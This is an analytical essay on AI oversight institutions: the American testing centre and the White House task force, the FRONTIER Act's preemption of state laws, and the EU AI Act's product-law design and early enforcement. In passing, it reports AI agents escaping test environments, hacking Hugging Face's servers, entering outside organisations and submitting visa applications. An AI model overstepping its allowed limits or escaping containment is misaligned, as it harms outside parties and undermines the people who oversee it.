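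Clayton's background may matter as much as the intelligence post. According to the director's office, ODNI, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, which could make them comparable to ordinary government oversight. Misleading investors about an audit could be costly, but securities law mainly protects investors, and a company could tell them the truth about a model that was dangerous to everyone else.

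### A new layer, or a replacement?

The case for calling this layering is that the Force was added on top of CAISI without taking over CAISI's main job. Curi reported in October that the voluntary reviews of new models remained in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, and had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Force has no known testing laboratory and is supposed to last only 120 days. Kupor suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, in which case CAISI could keep testing models for the government.

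Displacement is easier to see in contacts with companies. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the Force now handles warnings about incidents. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan also reports that Clayton, the vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, attended the 3 December meeting that set the Accord's deadlines.

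The Jerusalem Post reports that officials and companies at the meeting also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". NIST writes the federal government's cryptographic standards, so it had more expertise on this subject than the Force's leaders.

CAISI has lost some independence in a less formal way. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because a president who pays more attention to a testing office has more reason to increase its budget and to control what it says.

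The evidence so far supports describing the change in testing as layering and the change in relations with companies as early displacement. If CAISI keeps testing but the Force receives the incident reports and negotiates what developers must do, CAISI could become a technical contractor to a political body. Some of this would have been hard to avoid, because NIST has no authority to coordinate the Pentagon and the FTC and lacks the standing to summon chief executives.

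Trump also wants the Force to do two jobs that can conflict, keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double mandate. The Force's members disagree about how to balance the two. Curi reports that Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael, who will design the incident-reporting system, are wary of slowing companies down.

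The Force may not disappear in February. Like the Federal Radio Commission, it may reach its deadline with work unfinished. The Accord's standards for internal controls are due less than two weeks before the Force's 120 days run out. Someone will still have to check whether companies follow them, and extending the Force would be easier than handing the work to a centre with no permanent director.

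### Other hosts and the international network

Japan and Singapore placed their institutes even further from law enforcement. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security and runs examinations for IT engineers. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre has the freedom of a university but depends on others to turn its findings into policy. Like Britain and the United States, both countries started from an existing organisation.

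Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to connect AI safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The AI Office represented the European Union and, unlike most other members, has legal powers over developers.

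The members have run joint tests, partly to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. Such work could produce increasing returns. The most likely source is Inspect, the British institute's free software framework for testing models, released in May 2024. Other testers, including the research organisation METR, have adopted it. Changing to another framework would mean rewriting their tests, although software is much easier to replace than a nuclear industry's reactor design.

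In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, which could give it more influence over common methods than its share of the AI industry would suggest.

### What lasted

Names have been the least durable feature. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The House bill, if passed unchanged, would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which the centre has never been called. NIST renamed its main web page on AI even faster. *Super intelligence* (2017) had its present title by 30 September 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to use the term, but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

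Stated purposes changed more slowly and less completely. Both governments moved from a broad idea of safety towards national security, and the American centre also took on helping industry. Tests for hacking and biological weapons continued in both countries.

Britain's institute has retained staff better than its American counterpart, whose first director left soon after Trump took office and has had several successors. Methods and company relationships have lasted better than staff. Five American developers have testing agreements with CAISI, up from two in 2024, and at least the original two accepted new terms when the government's priorities changed.

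### The five questions

No other option appears to have come close to being chosen in either country. The senators' licensing body needed a law that Congress was not about to pass, and NIST already had most of the relevant tasks. Britain had a well-funded task force in its science ministry before it had an institute. An informed observer could probably have guessed both hosts a few months earlier. The decision on Kyle's plan for an arm's-length body may have been more open, because the minister responsible for the institute had publicly supported it.

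Switching has become harder for the testers than for the companies. Testers have built tools, hired specialists and arranged access to secrets, and a move could disrupt all of this. A developer can give the same model to another office under a similar agreement, and most of the Accord's signers now deal with both CAISI and the Force. This may be why relationships with companies survived each reorganisation so easily.

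The American institute outlasted the administration that created it and the executive order it was meant to support. Its survival is weak evidence of lock-in, because governments need to test models at least as much as they did in 2023. But that need does not explain why the work is still done within a standards agency, on a budget of about $10 million, when models have become much more capable. The original decision to put the work there may be holding the institute back, since Congress now argues about how much to add to a small testing budget.

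None of the changes required a repeal, because neither institute had a law of its own to protect its original purpose. Lutnick converted the American institute to a new purpose, Kyle narrowed the purpose of the British one, and Trump layered the Force on top of CAISI.

Political interests explain CAISI's limited role at least as well as its original placement in NIST does. The Biden administration put the testing office there when it could not get a regulator through Congress. The Trump administration kept it there while rejecting mandatory approval of new models. Stronger evidence of path dependence would be a government that wanted a regulator and had the votes to create one, but enlarged the testing office instead because moving its work would be too difficult.

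## Congress and the states: who will hold the legal mandate

CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot stop a company from releasing one. In July 2026 six members of the House introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give its parent department that power. The bill would also bar states from making certain rules for AI developers, although California, New York and Illinois already have such rules. Congress therefore has to decide what the rules should be and who may change them later, and its decision about who may change them could easily last longer than the rules.

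### Why legislators care about procedure

In the late 1980s the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll argued that Congress spends so much effort telling agencies how to reach decisions because it often can't overrule the decisions it dislikes.

Suppose a safety rule can be anywhere from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). The House wants 3, the Senate wants 7, and they pass a law meant to set the rule at 5. The agency's staff prefer 7 and issue a rule at 7. The House would like to restore the deal, but the Senate now has what it wanted and will not vote for a change. In this example, the agency can pick any point between 3 and 7 without Congress passing a new law to override it.

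Legislators who expect this write procedures that steer the agency from the start. A law on river pollution might make the agency publish each permit sixty days before it takes effect, and let fishing associations challenge it in court. The associations then watch the agency at their own expense, even after the law's sponsors have left office.

Terry Moe, who explained why an agency's creators restrict its powers, added that the losing side also helps write the law. Opponents who can block a bill trade their consent for features that weaken the agency. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, business groups distrusted the Labor Department, which they thought was too close to the unions. Congress gave the department the power to write rules and inspect factories, but put the research institute in another department and gave appeals to a separate commission. Each choice had a respectable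 justification, but together they left the department unable to carry out a policy on its own.

### The states move first

Under California's SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

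Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states largely agreed on what developers should do, but California directed incident reports to emergency managers, while New York directed them to a financial regulator.

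Opponents of state AI laws had already tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it found too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also asked for a proposal to Congress. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's view that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House would still let states enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI.

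### Three years, then no end date

The White House wanted preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same matter. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included it in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 4 June 2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but only for three years.

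This would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-made images, audio and video. NIST would have written voluntary standards to replace the watermarking rule. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", in the sheet's word, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version.

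The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its preemption of state laws made it do more harm than good.

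Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after taking the frontier rules out of the larger draft and revising them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a narrower preemption clause, which covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so preemption would last until Congress repealed it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets.

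The clause forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations". This wording could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that its obligations are not new.

The bill also leaves a gap in timing. It sets no later date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin when the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The largest companies would not need an outside verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one, and the licensing rules could take six months. For perhaps eighteen months, some of the federal duties would not yet apply and states could not fill the gap. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready, which seems a simple fix.

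### Who would enforce what

The July bill covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure from President Biden's revoked order. All such developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a serious incident within 72 hours. More duties apply to larger companies, judged by the previous three years:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
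- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an "independent verification organisation".

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. California's law has no equivalent of the verifier. The federal standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a large question to leave to a private firm, even a licensed one.

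| Who | Powers under the July bill |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (a new post) | Sets minimum requirements for frameworks, licenses verifiers, receives incident reports |
| Secretary of Commerce | Suspends or restricts a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| US Attorney General | Sues for up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
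| State attorneys general who opt in | Receive reports and sue over the ordinary duties, but not over emergency orders |
| Verifiers | Report on the largest developers at least every six months, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours |
| Federal district court in Washington | Reviews final emergency orders |

Registration is only a filing. Unlike a drug maker, a company does not need permission to release a model, and the government has to find a reason to stop it. A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that, in one incident, the model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

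To impose an emergency order, the Secretary would first make a preliminary decision and issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have thirty days from that request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if the company used all ten days and the Secretary used all thirty, only five would remain to replace it with a final order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by showing again that the danger exists.

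No federal official except the Secretary, not even the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish the reasons for a final order, with secrets redacted, so outsiders would learn more than they did when Claude Fable was restricted.

Several of these clauses look like the steering that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe. State attorneys general could sue even if a later administration lost interest in the law, and the Secretary would have three days to tell four congressional committees about an emergency order. But a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, so a weak federal suit could delay a stronger state one.

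Other clauses are closer to Moe's account. The Under Secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the computing threshold. The bill also shields verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

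The bill's text alone cannot show who asked for these provisions. Verifiers may need immunity because nobody would take the work without it, which is also why reactor builders wanted a liability limit in 1957. The sponsors also left out the earlier draft's whistleblower protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the bill, had considered that protection the draft's best provision, and it points out that an employee could be fired for using the new confidential reporting channel. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a similar objection. California's whistleblower protections might survive preemption, since employment is not among the three preempted subjects.

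### A ceiling, a deadline or a floor

Democrats will take over the majority in January 2027 after their gains in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum and let states set stricter ones. It would also add corrective orders and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

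The sponsors have proposed three different relationships with the states in under six months. The proposals differ mainly in who would need a new act of Congress to get what they want later.

| Version | If Congress then does nothing | Who needs a new federal law |
|---|---|---|
| June draft: ceiling for three years | States regain their powers | Companies that want one national rule |
| July bill: ceiling with no end date | States stay barred | States that want stricter rules |
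| November revision: floor | States can keep adding rules | Companies that want one national rule |

Suppose Congress has a 10% chance each year of passing a law on this question. The chance that it passes none in three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. In that case, the states would get their powers back under the June draft but not under the July bill. The 10% figure is invented, but Congress fails to act often enough for the default to matter a great deal. A deadline would also change the odds, because companies would lobby hard as it approached. Congress extended both the radio commission and the nuclear liability limit when their time ran out, so the three-year ceiling might not have been as temporary as it looked.

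A federal ceiling benefits developers immediately by giving them one set of rules to follow. By November 2026, the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the new Congress for federal AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Companies would then build their audits and reporting around the federal system, which would give them a reason to defend it. Meanwhile, the states would lose the staff and incident reports they need to regulate well. If Congress lifted the ceiling ten years later, California would have to start again.

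A federal floor benefits state officials, who keep their offices, and each new state law creates jobs that depend on it. The burden falls on developers, who may face several sets of duties for the same model. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for California, so the strictest large state may in practice set part of the national rule. Companies therefore have a lasting reason to ask Congress for a ceiling. Governors and attorneys general of both parties have a reason to resist, and the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that they can do so quite effectively.

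The stakes are higher because the first federal law may be poor, or a court may strike it down. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. State law served as a backup for net neutrality when California's rules outlived the federal ones. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's duties but left its preemption clause in place, neither federal nor state rules would apply, though a court might well strike down both the duties and the clause.

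The case for a federal ceiling on state safety rules is still reasonable. A model released in one state is available in all of them, and fifty separate incident forms would not help in an emergency. But Congress could make one federal incident report satisfy every state and still let states set stricter safety rules.

### Rival claims

Senator Marsha Blackburn's framework would spread the work across more of the government. According to her office, developers would report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, which would also accept anonymous incident reports from developers' employees. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum safeguards, and the White House science office would recommend updates every year. The framework would also override state laws on catastrophic risk. It agrees with the July bill on much of what developers should do, but the July bill would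 have them report to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

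The charge is somewhat persuasive for the assessments and evaluators, because a large company can absorb their cost more easily than a small one. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Capture could also happen later. If a handful of developers train all the evaluators and later hire them, the regulator may come to see risks as the developers do, whatever Amodei intended.

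A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the only one of these proposals with a new department, which makes it the clearest break with existing institutions. It is probably also the least likely to pass as written. Reason reported that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

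### The fight over committees

Whichever agency gets the mandate will answer to committees of Congress, and members are also competing to oversee it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Science Committee had already approved the bill to put CAISI into law. But emergency notices under the FRONTIER Act would go to Energy and Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the two judiciary committees, and the act does not mention CAISI. Passing only one of the bills would strengthen one House committee's claim to the subject.

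Senators disagree over whether to create a separate AI committee before the new Congress meets in January. The case for one is that AI now affects defence, labour, commerce and the courts. But every existing committee would have to give up part of its remit, and a chair who loses a subject also loses hearings, staff and the attention of the companies concerned.

Jurisdiction also tends to last because of how bills are assigned. The political scientist David King found that the House's parliamentarians, who decide where new bills go, rely heavily on precedent. The result is a fairly pure form of increasing returns, in which handling one AI bill gives a committee a better claim to the next. That claim helps it hire specialists, who make it the natural place for later AI bills.

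Even a severe shock may not break the pattern. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks found that the leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, and urged Congress to concentrate oversight. Ten years later the number had not fallen. But Congress did abolish the powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, after 31 years, and three years after breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission. Other committees gained from its end, which probably made closing it easier than reforming a whole committee system.

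Unable to change the committees, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November to work around them. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that the caucus will refine and endorse bills and arrange quick briefings after incidents. A caucus can recruit supporters for a bill but cannot amend it or send it to the floor.

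### The five questions

Other options have come close to adoption. The House passed a ten-year ban on state enforcement in 2025, and the same two sponsors later proposed a temporary ceiling and a permanent one before Trahan proposed a floor. These are serious rival designs with named backers, which the history of CAISI's location lacks. The question of who may regulate therefore looks like an open juncture.

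The content of the rules is much more settled than who will hold the legal mandate. The FRONTIER Act reuses the Biden order's 10²⁶ threshold and bases its central duty on the companies' frameworks. It defines a catastrophe in almost the same words as California's law, as harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A continuing need for safety rules might explain why Congress wants a law, but not why the bill uses the same two numbers as California. The sponsors were working from a text that state legislators, companies and lawyers already understood.

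A sudden shock did not produce these designs either. The bill's June draft already covered models that evade oversight when, in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gave the bill's supporters a new argument, and in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As with the drug laws of 1962, the incident added urgency to a proposal that was already largely written.

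Switching is still easy. Three state governments have begun to build expertise and companies have adapted their documents, but no federal staff or licensed verifiers yet depend on any of these bills. That will change soon after one passes. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) already advises companies to check their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to ensure that any voluntary commitments fit their obligations under state law.

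SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so it is too early to ask whether the state laws have outlived the conditions that produced them. Preemption would be an unusual kind of displacement, because California's statute would stay on the books unchanged while the state's Attorney General could no longer enforce much of it. If Congress later lifted the preemption, the old duties, written for the models of 2025, might apply again.

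Party control explains the latest turn at least as well as any earlier choice. Trahan proposed the floor about two weeks after the elections, when Democrats could expect more say over the bill. But the Republican president can still veto it, and companies that accepted new federal duties in return for a single national rule may not accept those duties without it. If a law can pass only with a ceiling on state rules, the ceiling's expiry date will be the clause to watch.

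## The European Union: AI rules built on product-safety law

While Congress was still drafting federal rules for AI developers, the European Union had begun to enforce its own. Much of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows a method the EU has used since 1985 for goods such as toys, lifts and machines. In July 2026 legislators postponed some of the Act's main duties a few days before they were due to apply, but left its rules for the most capable models in place.

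### How a toy gets its CE mark

In the early 1980s European governments were trying to agree on common technical rules, product by product and in great detail. Any one of them could block a rule, and some rules took many years. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach", under which EU law states only what a product must achieve. For a toy, it works like this:

1. EU law sets an essential requirement, for example that small parts must not choke a child.
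2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks European standards bodies to work out the details, such as how small a loose part may be. Industry experts do much of this work.
3. A manufacturer that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the toy meets the requirement. A manufacturer that ignores the standard has to prove safety in some other way.
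4. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment. It checks the toy itself or, for riskier products, pays a "notified body", usually a private testing firm that a national government has approved.
5. The manufacturer adds the CE mark and sells the toy. National authorities can test it later and order it off the market.

Unlike the FDA's approval process, the EU's method does not require a government official to approve a product before sale. The method also has increasing returns, because each new product law can use the same standards bodies, testing firms and legal vocabulary. This makes the method the easiest choice for the next law.

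### The 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act defines four levels of risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, requires some systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, and leaves most AI alone. The template from product law applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that already have their own EU laws, such as surgical robots. Others are on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

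The Commission's impact assessment compared this plan with a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and requirements for all AI regardless of risk. None of these would have created a general approval agency like the FDA. The EU's legal powers also favoured a product law. Article 114 of its treaty lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely, but the EU has no comparable general power over AI safety. An observer who knew this could probably have predicted the design before the Commission announced it.

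The product-safety template suited general-purpose AI models badly. A product such as a toy has an intended purpose, and the 2021 proposal based its duties on the intended purpose of an AI system. But a general-purpose model has many possible uses, from writing poems to ranking job applicants. Its developer could say that it had no high-risk purpose, while a small firm that built a recruitment tool on it would have to answer for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

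Fundamental rights were the other difficulty. Engineers can measure the force that breaks a toy, but whether a recruitment tool treats women unfairly is partly a legal and political question. Outside checks are also limited. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may currently need a check by a notified body among the listed sensitive uses. Developers of the rest check their own work. Legislators later required some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, a duty that has little to do with product safety.

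### After ChatGPT

National governments and the European Parliament were still amending the proposal when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Governments had been discussing clauses on general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the version they agreed on 6 December 2022 already contained some. ChatGPT made this existing issue much more urgent. In June 2023 Parliament voted to make developers of general-purpose models assess and reduce their risks.

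In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so they needed only one ally.

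Negotiators still agreed on the chapter in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out. Later guidelines define such a model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

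Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify smaller models as having systemic risk.

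The European number is also easier to change than California's, which only the legislature can alter. The Commission can adjust it without a new law unless Parliament or the governments object, normally within three months. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either opposes it. The American radio commission, by contrast, needed a vote of Congress to continue.

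The autumn of 2023 looks like a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, because three large governments backed a serious alternative. Collier and Munck would wait to see whether the result lasts before calling it one. The opponents also got part of what they wanted, because the law lets developers use a voluntary code to show they are meeting their binding duties.

### An office instead of an agency

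The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and 2019. The 2021 proposal did not include one, but Stix thought that year that an agency was "not unlikely" within ten years. Stix discussed four possible roles for it: coordinating national efforts, analysing problems, developing methods and investigating. Parliament's 2023 text would have set up an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, though mostly to coordinate national authorities.

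The Commission instead created the AI Office inside its digital department in January 2024, before the Act was final. Stix had suggested that a new body might be quicker and cheaper to set up than restructuring an old one. The Commission got some of the advantages of both approaches, since it could design a new office but use the department's staff and budget.

The drawback is that the AI Office answers to the European Commission, which also wants a stronger European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The Office's lead scientific adviser, appointed in 2026, will work on both AI adoption and model testing. This is a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power.

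The 2026 amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can inspect company premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The amendments also call for the office to have enough permanent technical staff, but don't set a number.

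Stix's ten-year forecast runs until 2031, so it could still come true. But the AI Office already coordinates and investigates, and each new power it gains leaves less for a separate agency to add. An agency now seems more likely to come from splitting the Office off from the European Commission, as Congress split the AEC, than from starting afresh.

### A code in place of standards

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter drew on the frameworks leading companies had already written. CADE Project's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign and that Meta had refused, arguing that the rules stifled innovation. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

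The code plays the role that harmonised standards play in ordinary product law, but it has less legal force. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. For the newest and most powerful AI products, the EU has therefore kept the practice of leaving details to experts but dropped much of the legal structure around it.

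### The high-risk rules slip

The regulatory procedures for high-risk systems were in place, but the standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how developers should manage quality, came out only in October 2026.

National governments were late too. They were due to tell the Commission in August 2025 which office would be their contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

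In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk AI would have started once standards and other guidance were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for sensitive uses would have applied. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

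The legislators blamed the delay on standards arriving late and national authorities being set up late, so much of it came from the template. They could have relied more on "common specifications", which the Commission can issue if standards are missing, but chose to give the standards bodies more time. This is better evidence of path dependence than the original choice of template, because by then everyone could see the problems caused by waiting for standards.

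Some oversight of AI also moved back to older product laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. By August 2027 it must also identify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties there. Testing firms approved under those laws may assess AI before getting separate approval under the AI Act, provided they apply for it by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers and testing firms had spent decades adapting to these laws, and legislators found it easier to adjust the AI Act to fit them than to change them.

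In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the requirements for high-risk AI without fixing what Raposo considers excessive demands. The changes did leave most of the requirements as they were. But the delay also exempts some products for years, because a company that puts a system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

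### Enforcement against model developers

The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. These duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

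Officials had planned to start enforcement gently. One told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

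The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received requests (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

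In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had entered three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these cases as the AI Act's first real test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them.

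The product template probably explains part of that disagreement. Product law applies once a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before that point. But unlike a toy that is still in the factory, an AI agent in a company's test environment can harm outsiders by hacking their servers, as the summer's incidents showed. If the exemption protects developers in such cases, the EU will have strong powers over released models but weak ones over some of the most dangerous moments in their development.

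On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What bent and what held

| Part of the Act | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unchanged |
| Banned practices | One more, against AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
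| Duties for high-risk AI | Postponed by 12 or 16 months |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Moved to the machinery law |
| Duty to train staff about AI | Softened to supporting their learning |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Kept, with enforcement on schedule |
| AI Office | More powers |

The EU mostly kept the duties already in force but delayed those that had not yet taken effect. This fits the theory of path dependence quite well. Model developers had signed a code and written documents to match it, and the AI Office had hired people to check them. Few companies had finished preparing for the high-risk duties because they were still waiting for the standards, so little prevented a delay.

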